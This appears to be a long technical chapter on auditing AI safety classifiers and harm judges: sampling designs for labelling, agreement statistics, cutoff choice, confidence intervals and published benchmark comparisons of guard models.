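*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) builds on an earlier result that gives the best probability of selecting each output for labeling. For estimating recall, this is proportional to the square root of the probability that the output is harmful, multiplied by s if the judge passed the output and by 1 − s if the judge flagged it. In System A, a borderline response should be about seven times as likely to enter the sample as a low-scoring one, and a flagged response between four and five times as likely. These ratios are much smaller than the ratios between harm rates, since borderline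 responses are 54 times as likely to be harmful as low-scoring ones.

Very unequal weights make an estimate unstable, because a few heavy items dominate it. The usual warning sign is Kish's effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², where w_i = 1/π_i

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of labels. The design with all 454 flagged responses and 250 from each of the other two groups used 954 labels, with weights of 1, 2 and 36, which gives an effective sample size of 304. This is a fair guide to how well the sample describes the whole population, but it doesn't reflect how many harmful responses the sample contains. The sample contains about 175, whereas a random sample of 304 would contain 6. A team should therefore track both the effective sample size and the number of harmful responses.

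*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two methods. The combined design splits the items into strata, gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size, and samples items within it with probabilities that depend on their scores. The paper measures the savings in labels on six classification tasks, none of which involves harm. The table gives each design's efficiency relative to random sampling. A figure of 4 means that random sampling would need about four times as many labels to reach the same error.

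| Task | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary yes-or-no classifier | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Same | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

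The largest reductions in labeling come where errors are rarest, which is encouraging for harm audits. Importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling on the breast cancer data, where the score pointed to the wrong cases, and adding stratification corrected this. But importance sampling alone did better than the combination on the proprietary classifier with 2,500 labels, and on another digits dataset with 80 labels, where it scored 3.44 against 2.20.

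These savings apply to the overall error rate, which counts both false flags and misses. System A's judge makes 294 false flags and 40 misses, so a sample designed to estimate its overall error rate would mostly target false flags. A team that wants to estimate recall has to set its selection probabilities to target misses, and its savings may well be smaller than those in the table.

### Adaptive sampling

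An adaptive design uses the labels from each batch to choose which items to label next. Poms and colleagues start with 10 labels and double the batch size each round. After every batch, they fit a curve that turns the classifier's raw scores into estimated probabilities that an item is positive. They use those probabilities to recalculate each item's chance of being selected, then draw the next batch. The final estimate is a weighted average over the later rounds.

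They tested the method by estimating F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for image classifiers covering 1,000 categories, each rare within a large collection. For equally accurate estimates, it needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods, with most of the advantage below about 300 labels. On smaller collections, the other methods caught up once people had labelled most of the relevant images. Labels chosen for one classifier could be reused to evaluate others, which at most doubled the mean squared error. A team comparing several harm judges could therefore use one audit sample for all of them, provided it records each item's probability of selection.

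Marsigli and Lopez de Haro compared their one-batch design with adaptive importance sampling. On MNIST, the adaptive method was more efficient, at 10.3 against 9.0 with 100 labels and 12.8 against 9.3 with 1,400. On the breast cancer data with 50 labels, it was less efficient, at 1.2 against 1.7. Adaptive designs also need annotators who can return labels between rounds, so a team that sends a single batch to a labelling service will usually do better with a fixed design.

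### Pinterest's daily sample

The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses importance sampling every day to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, so a violating post with a million views counts far more than one with ten. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which had run for more than a year across several policy areas.

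Each post j gets a sampling weight from its views that day, C_j, and from a risk score, r_j, that Pinterest's enforcement models produce:

w_j = C_j × (r_j^γ + ε)

A post's chance of selection on each draw, p_j, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The exponent γ, which is 1 in production, controls how strongly the sample favours risky posts. The small positive floor ε keeps every post eligible. Posts without a risk score, such as new uploads, get a substitute such as the day's median score, since otherwise they would be left out of the measurement.

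The computer doesn't need to hold all the posts in memory. For each post it draws a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U) / w_j and keeps the m posts with the smallest results. Heavily weighted posts tend to get small results, so they enter the sample more often. A language model then labels the sampled posts as violating (Y_j = 1) or not (Y_j = 0), and a ratio estimator undoes the unequal selection:

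estimated share of views = Σ (C_j × Y_j / p_j) / Σ (C_j / p_j)

The risk score affects only which posts the language model reads. Because the formula divides by p_j, a change in the score model should make the estimate noisier but not bias it. Dobi and colleagues tested this by simulating 300,000 posts, 0.5% of them violating, with 10,000 labels a day. When they severely degraded the risk score, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth and the confidence interval widened by 63%. The effective sample size barely changed, but the violating share of the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, so the dashboards also show the count of violating posts.

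The simulation also shows that favouring risky posts too strongly widens the interval. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few very large weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violating posts.

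In production, with the same number of labels, sampling by both views and risk score found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating posts in three policy areas as sampling by views alone. The saving in labels will be smaller than those ratios suggest. In the simulation, a sample with nearly four times as many violating posts gave an interval that random sampling by views could have matched with about 3.4 times as many labels. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's weekly average.

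The labels come from a language model, so Pinterest also has to validate the model. Before launching a metric, the team compares the model's measurements with majority votes of three human reviewers, and launches only if the difference is within a limit set for that policy. After launch, people label a random part of each day's sample, and the team retests the model on new sets labelled by experts. The posts for these human checks need to be drawn by the same weighted procedure as the model's sample. The model may do worse on risky or widely seen posts, and an unweighted test set would then give error rates for a different mix of posts from the one the model labels.

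Dobi and colleagues scored human and language-model reviewers against expert labels in two policy areas. A majority vote of three people had an F1 score 3.4 and 2.7 points higher than a single trained reviewer. A majority vote of three language models scored 1.8 and 0.6 points lower than the single reviewer. In the first area, the models also caught 5 points less of the violating content, but raised fewer false flags. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates and the models' absolute error rates confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the published trend.

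### Outputs with no chance of selection

Every weighted formula above divides by an output's chance of selection, so an output with no chance of selection can't be given a weight. If some of these outputs are harmful, the estimate is wrong however many labels the team collects. The danger is greatest when the team uses the judge's score to pick the sample, because this excludes the outputs the judge is most confident about, including its confident mistakes.

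If a team skipped the low-scoring responses in System A and sampled only from the 954 flagged and borderline ones, its estimate would settle on 160 / 190, or 84%, because it would never see the 10 misses among the low-scoring responses. More labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The error is small here because the judge's scores are fairly good. It could be far larger for a toxicity classifier that passes dangerous instructions written in civil language, like the one Wan and colleagues tested. If the classifier also scored those instructions near zero, auditors who read only its highest-scoring responses would find very few of them and might conclude that there was little to miss.

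Poms and colleagues deliberately accept some of this bias. For rare categories they sample only from the highest-scoring items, starting with six times as many as the classifier flagged and widening the range each round. They report that when labels are few, the gain in stability far outweighs the bias. By their rule, a sample from System A would start with the top 2,724 responses and reach 8,172 by the fifth round, which leaves little out. For one of their image categories, with about 1,200 images in a collection of more than a million, the fifth round would still cover less than 2% of the collection. They also tested labelling the top-scoring items without weights, which overestimated F1 because it missed the false negatives.

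A tiny floor can fail in much the same way. Pinterest's simulation uses an ε of one in a million, which makes the estimator unbiased in theory. But if a group of harmful posts had risk scores near zero, the sample would almost never include one, and when it did, the estimate would jump. The floor should be high enough that the lowest-scoring group gets a useful number of labels every time, and the rule of three gives that number. Stratifying by a different model's score also helps, since two models are less likely to be confidently wrong about the same outputs.

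Audits that search for missed harm have the same limitation. Singh and colleagues took 336 flagged Bluesky images and found the most similar unflagged post for each. Among these, people found 36 harmful posts that the moderation system had missed. In 22 cases the image classifier's score was just under Bluesky's cutoff, and in the other 14 Bluesky's rules ignored the category in which the image scored highly. These findings are useful for repairing the filter. However, the 36 out of 336, or 10.7%, does not bound recall in either direction, although Singh and colleagues present it as a lower bound on the loss of recall. They chose the posts for their similarity to flagged ones, so the selection probabilities are unknown.

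### Recall reporting under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues propose interpreting it as precision and recall. Their keyword filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

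They connect each measure to a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Precision measures how often removals are justified, which matters because removing a lawful post interferes with freedom of expression. Recall measures how often harmful posts are removed, and leaving up a discriminatory post fails the right to non-discrimination. They propose stratified sampling to limit labelling costs, because an excessive reporting duty would interfere with the freedom to conduct a business. A regulator would still have to decide whether "harmful" means illegal or against the platform's own rules, and whether to measure recall over all visible posts or only those that users have reported.

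Wei and colleagues tried the proposal on personal attacks in six Reddit forums, labelling 400 visible comments from each across eight score bands. They calculated that stratification would cut the labels needed by 15% to 42%, even though they had trained the scoring model on a different forum. Moderators' estimated recall ranged from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper bounds, since the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and counted every removal as correct. The r/legaladvice figure is probably far too high because its moderators also remove many off-topic comments.

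The printed confidence intervals look too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the rate of attacks among visible comments is 1.5%, or 6 attacks in 400 labels, with an interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. By the paper's calculation, estimating the rate to within a fifth of its true value would take about 5,000 stratified labels. An interval from 400 labels should be nearly four times as wide as the printed one, which would put recall in r/legaladvice between about 76% and 95%. The gap between the two forums would remain even with intervals this wide.

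The rules have since become more specific. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* required platforms to collect data in a standard format from 1 July 2025, with the first harmonised reports due at the beginning of 2026. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that platforms must now report "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and the method behind each figure. The template still doesn't define accuracy. A platform could report the share of removals that users did not overturn on appeal, which takes almost no effort to measure and improves if the platform grants fewer appeals. The wording also fits recall poorly, because the misses are in the content that the system did not remove.

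Agarwal and colleagues show that a platform can use its existing records to put an upper limit on its recall. When a user reports a post that the system had left up, and the platform then removes it under the same rules and evidence, the platform has confirmed a miss. With T correct removals and C confirmed misses, recall can be no higher than T / (T + C). Users report only some of the harmful posts they see, so C is too low and the limit is too high, but uneven reporting can't push the limit below the true recall. In their example, a platform with a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses can't have a recall above 88%, even if every removal was correct.

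The ceiling on recall does not hold if T leaves out harmful posts that other systems or moderators removed, or if many of the confirmed misses were not violations. T also has to be an upper limit on correct removals, because a low estimate would make the ceiling too low. For System A, suppose that user reports confirm 25 of the 40 misses. If people have read all 454 flagged responses and found the 160 harmful ones, recall is at most 160 / 185, or 86%. If nobody has read them, all 454 flags could be correct, so the ceiling is 454 / 479, or 95%.

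## Measuring agreement item by item

Once people have labelled an audit sample, a team can fill in the table of judge labels against human labels and calculate how well the two agree. Researchers mostly use seven statistics, which can give very different impressions of the same judge. The sampling weights from the previous section apply to all seven.

### Seven statistics for one judge

| Statistic | Calculation | Question it answers | System A |
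|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Items where judge and human match / all items | How often is the judge right? | 96.7% |
| Precision | True positives / flagged items | How likely is a flagged text to be harmful? | 35% |
| Recall (s) | True positives / harmful items | How much of the harm does the judge catch? | 80% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Are precision and recall both high? | 0.49 |
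| Balanced accuracy | (s + 1 − f) / 2 | How often would the judge be right if half the items were harmful? | 0.885 |
| Cohen's kappa (κ) | (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | How far do judge and human agree beyond what their flagging rates would produce? | 0.47 |
| AUROC | Area under the curve of s against f at every cutoff | How likely is a harmful text to score higher than a harmless one? | 0.95 |

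F1 leaves out the 9,506 harmless responses that System A's judge correctly passed. Kappa includes them but corrects for agreement expected by chance. The judge flags 4.54% of responses and the humans flag 2%. If both flagged at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.0454 × 0.02 + 0.9546 × 0.98, or 93.6% of responses. They actually agree on 96.7%, which is 3.0 points above chance out of a possible 6.4, so kappa is 0.47.

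AUROC uses the judge's scores, not just its verdicts, to measure how well it ranks harmful texts above harmless ones before a cutoff is chosen. The previous section divided System A's responses into flagged, borderline and low-scoring bands. Across all pairs of one harmful and one harmless response, the share in which the harmful response is in the higher band is 0.95, counting ties as half. With only the judge's yes-or-no verdicts, the same calculation gives 0.885, which is the balanced accuracy.

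A judge can have an AUROC of 0.95 even when two in three of its flags are wrong, because the curve covers every possible f, including values like 50% that nobody would use. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) shows the problem better, since a judge that scores at random gets an AUPRC equal to θ, or 0.02 here. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) uses AUPRC on 41,944 request–response pairs from seven models, in which at least 93% of the responses to malicious requests were safe. Classifiers trained on these pairs reached an AUPRC of up to 0.885 when they were given the response, but only 0.05 to 0.51 when they were given the request alone.

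### What rarity does to each statistic

The next table keeps System A's judge at s = 0.80 and f = 0.03 and changes only the share of harmful items.

| Harmful share (θ) | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging | Precision | F1 | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.5% | 50% | 96% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.885 |
| 2% | 96.7% | 98% | 35% | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.885 |
| 0.2% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.885 |

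A team that tested this judge on a half-harmful set would report a precision of 96%, and its moderators would then find that two flags in three were wrong. Precision, F1 and kappa from a balanced test set do not carry over to deployment. The error rates s and f may carry over, if the test items resemble the deployed system's outputs, which the next section examines. A team can then work out the precision to expect at its own harm rate:

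precision = θs / (θs + (1 − θ)f)

At θ = 50%, chance agreement is always one half and kappa equals Youden's J, here 0.77. This makes a kappa from a balanced test set look more informative than it is. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 between its language-model judges and humans on a balanced sample of 80 responses. If half of those responses were unsafe, s could be 0.87 with f at 0.13, or 0.76 with f at 0.02. At θ = 2%, the first pair would give a kappa of 0.18 and the second 0.54.

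A rare label also lowers kappa between human annotators. *CourtGuard* (2026) had three annotators label nine sets of responses and reports Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. In one set of 100 responses, the annotators were unanimous on 92% and had a kappa of 0.53. In another, they were unanimous on 93% and had a kappa of 0.89. The annotators agreed about equally often on both sets, but these figures imply that the rarer label made up about 6% of all labels in the first set and about 32% in the second.

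Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when one class is much larger than the other. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests judges of chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, prefers kappa to F1 on the grounds that kappa is robust to class imbalance. Its three judges had kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 with the human consensus. *Intent Laundering* (2026) uses percent agreement on the grounds that a large majority class makes kappa less informative. Both are partly right. A judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0, but its percent agreement can be high when harm is rare. However, a low kappa may come from a bad judge or from rare harm, so comparing kappas between datasets doesn't show which is responsible. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o's kappa with human annotators was 0.71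 for harmful instructions and 0.59 for conspiracy theories. Without the share of harmful items in each category, a reader can't tell how much of that gap is due to the judge.

The remedy is to publish the four counts. Anyone can calculate all the statistics except AUROC and AUPRC from them.

### The case for balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that teams should choose judges by balanced accuracy. Since it equals (J + 1) / 2, it ranks judges exactly as Youden's J does. It doesn't change with the harmful share of the test set or with which label counts as "positive". It also suits a team that wants to compare systems, because the judge shrinks any true difference in harm rates by the factor J:

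difference in q = J × difference in θ

A judge with a J of 0.77 would show a gap of 1 percentage point between two systems' harm rates as 0.77 points, provided s and f are the same for both.

Their main example has two judges and 1,000 items, of which 83 are violations:

| | True positives | False positives | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
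| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher than Judge A on accuracy, F1 and kappa (0.42 against 0.38 for kappa), but Collot and colleagues say Judge A is the correct choice. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, with each judge ranking five systems by harm rate. Choosing by balanced accuracy gave the judge with the best ranking 75% of the time, against 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

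The simulation drew s and f at random between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than chance, and it drew harm rates between 1% and 50%. Teams usually choose between fairly good judges and often face much rarer harm. Under those conditions, the noise from false flags matters too. Because flagged rates vary from sample to sample, the chance of detecting a small difference between two systems depends on J / √(q(1 − q)). On this measure, Judges A and B are almost equal at the example's harm rate of 8.3%. At a harm rate of 1%, Judge B would need about 10% fewer responses than Judge A to detect the same difference, despite its lower J.

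J weights s and f equally, which also makes it a poor fit for most other uses. In System A, one percentage point of s is 2 harmful responses and one point of f is 98 harmless ones. Choosing by J therefore means accepting up to 49 extra false flags to avoid one miss, and up to 499 at θ = 0.2%. That may be reasonable for threats of violence, but hardly for insults when each flag deletes a post. Collot and colleagues accept that some teams will care more about one kind of error and advise looking at the full table of errors as well.

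### Choosing the cutoff

Two possible cutoffs for System A's judge show how much the choice of statistic matters. The second also flags the 500 borderline responses.

| Cutoff | Harmful caught | False flags | s | f | J | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 160 | 294 | 0.80 | 0.030 | 0.77 | 35% | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Lower | 190 | 764 | 0.95 | 0.078 | 0.87 | 20% | 0.33 | 0.31 |

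J is higher at the lower cutoff, while F1 and kappa are higher at the current one. The lower cutoff catches 30 more harmful responses but adds 470 false flags, or about 16 for each catch. It is the better choice if missing a harmful response is worse than 16 false flags. A team can judge this from what it does with flagged responses, but not from an agreement statistic.

The team should choose the cutoff on one set of labelled items and measure s and f on another. A cutoff that looks best on a sample partly fits chance features of that sample, especially when it contains few harmful items. The drop in performance on new items can be small. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a classifier that scores each token (a word or part of a word) of a response as it appears. It flags the response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70. Its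 average F1 was 83.6 on the six test sets used to search for this rule and 83.3 on held-out halves.

Choosing a separate cutoff for each test set can make a larger difference. Qwen3Guard labels texts safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) takes the better mode on each test set before averaging. On seven sets of user requests, this gives its largest model an average F1 of 90.0, ahead of 87.0 for PolyGuard, a rival classifier. Using one mode throughout would give 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), both behind PolyGuard. On seven sets of responses, the same practice raised the smallest model's average by only 0.4 points. Deployed classifiers run on unlabelled traffic, so nobody can tell which mode would score better. *PGuard* (2026) sets its own thresholds on held-out validation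 data and runs Qwen3Guard in strict mode throughout.

### Intervals

In an unweighted sample, accuracy, precision, recall and f are simple proportions, so the Wilson interval works for each. It is a standard formula that works well even near 0% and 100%. Intervals for the other statistics can be calculated with the bootstrap, which draws items with replacement from the labelled sample to make a new sample of the same size, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the team drew the harmful and harmless items separately, the bootstrap should resample them separately too.

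Suppose a team tests System A's judge on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. The judge catches 80 of the harmful items and wrongly flags 3 of the harmless ones. The interval for s is 71% to 87%, and the interval for J is about 0.68 to 0.86, but the interval for f is 1.0% to 8.5%. With s held at 0.80, precision at θ = 2% would then be between 16% and 61%. Adding 900 harmless items, at the same rate of false flags, would narrow f to between 2.1% and 4.2% and precision to between 28% and 44%, but would barely change the interval for J. A balanced test set is therefore efficient for measuring J, but predicting precision when harm is rare takes many harmless items.

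*DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with images, reports only raw agreement. Its judge, Claude Opus 5.5, matched human safety judgments on 269 of 300 conversations, or 89.7%, with an interval of 86% to 93%. Many combinations of s and f would produce that figure. The humans also re-inspected the cases where they disagreed with the judge, which tends to raise agreement for the reason given in the section on human labels.

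### Human agreement as the comparison

People disagree about harm, so a judge's agreement with them is hard to interpret without knowing how well they agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people label 90 responses, with two people labeling each one. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and individual annotators, and 0.76 between annotators. Both figures are for pairs of individual raters, so the comparison is fair. But with 90 items, the human figure has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, so the judge could agree with people somewhat better than they agree with each other, or a good deal worse.

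It is unfair to compare how often a judge agrees with a majority vote to how often two humans agree with each other. In *Intent Laundering*, a judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 90% of 100 responses (interval 83% to 95%), while pairs of experts agreed on 82%. The paper concludes that the judge surpasses human agreement. But if each expert were right 90% of the time and made mistakes independently, pairs would also agree on 82%. A fourth expert of the same quality would match the majority of the other three on 88%, because the majority is more reliable than any one expert. Under these assumptions, the judge's 90% is about what one more expert would achieve.

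### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn this comparison into a statistical test of whether a language model could replace one of the human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

1. Set aside one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the annotator set aside.
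2. Give the judge a point for each item on which its share is at least as high as the annotator's. Give the annotator a point by the same rule, so that a tie earns both a point. Each side's average is its advantage probability.
3. Test whether the judge's probability is higher than the annotator's minus ε, an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
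4. Repeat for every annotator, and apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits false positives when a researcher runs several related tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the judge does strictly better than a crowd worker on 5 of 100 items, the worker does strictly better on 7, and they tie on 88. The judge's probability of doing at least as well as the worker is then 0.93, and the worker's probability of doing at least as well as the judge is 0.95. With ε at 0.1, the judge needs to beat 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, and the p-value is about 0.012. With three annotators, the correction counts this as a win if another annotator's p-value is below 0.018, and the judge then passes with two wins out of three.

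The value of ε often determines the result. When Calderon and colleagues tested four models on ten datasets with different values of ε, nearly all the models passed on nearly all the datasets with ε above 0.3, and nearly all failed with ε below 0.05. A team should therefore set and justify ε before seeing the results.

When harm is rare, a judge that never flags anything can easily pass the basic test. About 98 of 100 random responses from System A are harmless, so such a judge would tie with the annotator on nearly all of them. Calderon and colleagues found the same weakness in a dataset of summaries where 89% of the items had the same majority score. They correct for it by weighting each item by the inverse of its label's frequency, so that harmful and harmless items count equally overall. With only 2 harmful items in 100, though, the effective sample size falls to about 8, so the team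 would need a sample with many more harmful responses, which stratified sampling can supply. For hate speech, Calderon and colleagues also suggest giving extra weight to items that a single annotator flagged, because that person may be the only one from the targeted group and the only one to recognise an insult.

The test also requires the same annotators to label a shared set of items, but crowd workers often label only a few each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after, repeating this on bootstrap samples. The judge passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. About 100 items were often enough.

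This version of the test would catch the judge that never flags. Three readers with the error rates assumed earlier for System A would have an alpha of 0.42. Replacing one of them with a judge that never flags would reduce alpha to 0.20, below the test's minimum of 0.36. Using System A's own judge as the replacement would give an alpha of about 0.36, right at the minimum, so that judge would probably fail too.

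Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35% of cases with the default prompt. None passed on a set of hate speech ratings. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings, four passed when each used its best prompt. The researchers also ran the test within 13 groups of DICES-350 raters, defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group, and the other three models failed among Latinx raters. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.20, because judges that answer at random begin to pass when alpha is below 0.1. Alpha on DICES-350 was exactly at that 0.20 minimum. The test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with the humans.

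### Labelled test sets and recent scores

HAJailBench, the test set in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, is one of the largest, with 11,100 human-labelled responses from 11 model configurations to 100 harmful requests. One annotator scored each response from 1 to 10, as did a GPT-4o judge and a DeepSeek judge. If the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people reviewed the response without seeing the judges' scores. The share of harmful responses ranges from 5% to 59% across parts of the set.

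| Judge | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B, several copies debating | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, several copies debating | 0.64 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.05 |
| Llama Guard 3 | −0.01 |

GPT-4o's lead warrants some caution, because its own scores helped decide which labels people reviewed. The result for Llama Guard 3 is odd, because Wan and colleagues' counts imply a J of 0.92 for it on a different set. Either the responses in HAJailBench are far harder for it to judge or something went wrong in the set-up, and the kappa alone isn't enough to tell which.

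Developers of safety classifiers mostly report F1 on the same labelled response sets. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF contain answers with human safety labels, and XSTest contains answers to harmless requests that sound risky. The scores below are percentages from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

| Classifier | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average |
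|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 84.5 | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 81.4 | 57.6 | 78.5 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 86.7 | 69.8 | 86.6 | 92.7 | 86.1 | 79.5 | 83.6 |

HaloGuard 2.0 also averages 83.6 on these six sets, with a fifth as many parameters as the Qwen3Guard model. The scores are fairly reproducible, since *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 for Llama Guard 3 on five of the sets and each figure is within 1.2 points of the one here. The low scores on SafeRLHF may partly reflect different definitions of harm, since the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* notes that classifiers and datasets often follow conflicting policies.

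A classifier can have a high average F1 and still have a serious fault. Lenin and colleagues gave an early version of their classifier pairs of responses to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. It labelled both responses correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, because it had learned to judge the request and largely ignore the response. Its average F1 was still 72.8, higher than either Llama Guard model's. After they trained it on responses that targeted its errors, the average rose to 83.6 and false flags fell by 38%.

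The ranking of classifiers can also change when harm is rare. *RealGuard* reports F1, accuracy and recall for Llama Guard 3 and Roblox Guard 1.0 across its five response sets. If the five sets are pooled, these figures imply that about 42% of the responses are harmful. They also give rough error rates for both classifiers.

| Classifier | s | f | J | F1 on the test sets | F1 at θ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
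| Llama Guard 3 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

Roblox Guard is well ahead on the test sets but behind at θ = 2%, because its false flags would then outnumber its correct flags by 11 to 1. Both false positive rates are probably much lower on everyday conversations, where few harmless answers touch on weapons or drugs. To find out which classifier is better for its own system, a team would have to measure s and f on that system's outputs.

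## Testing the judge on the outputs it will actually score

A judge's error rates are averages over different kinds of text, so they move when the mix of texts changes. If a_k is the share of harmful outputs that belong to kind k, and the judge catches a share s_k of that kind, then:

s = Σ a_k × s_k

The judge's sensitivity s is an average over kinds of harmful output, and its false positive rate f is an average over kinds of harmless output, so both depend on the mix of outputs. Suppose 150 of System A's 200 harmful responses are plain instructions and 50 are stories containing the instructions. If the judge catches 135 of the plain instructions and 25 of the stories, s is 160/200, or 0.80. If an update led System A to write half of its harmful responses as stories, s would fall to 0.70 with no change to the judge. Now suppose the judge wrongly flags 90 of 9,000 everyday answers (1%) and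 204 of 800 answers that refuse or discuss something dangerous (about 26%), so f is 3%. In a red-teaming test, refusals and discussions of danger might make up half of the harmless answers, and f would then be about 13%.

Real judges' error rates can shift this much between two models from the same family. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 harmful responses from Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 from Llama 3, so s fell from 0.77 to 0.38. Of the 16 it missed on Llama 3, 14 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged about 2% of Llama 2's harmless responses and 7% of Llama 3's, and nearly all the Llama 3 responses it wrongly flagged were refusals. Errors that differ between systems can also reverse a ranking, which a later section covers.

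A change of policy can have a similar effect, because the judge may keep applying the old one. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found them unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from what the models already treated as unsafe. A team that rewrites its harm criterion should therefore measure s and f again, even if it has put the new wording in the judge's prompt.

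### Style, length and apologies

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured how style affects judges' verdicts. They took 100 responses with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story without changing the content. New human labels matched the originals on at least 99% of items in every style, so any change in the verdicts was the judge's error.

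| Judge | s, original | s, story | f, original | f, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The harm rate measured by the HarmBench classifier fell from 55% to 39% when the responses were rewritten as stories, though people still labelled half of them harmful. Rewriting them as bullet lists changed little. The sample has only 50 harmful items, so WildGuard's five extra misses could be chance. The HarmBench classifier's twelve extra misses are less likely to be. The design is easy to copy because each response serves as its own control, and a team can check whether the rewriting preserved the harm by relabelling the rewritten items.

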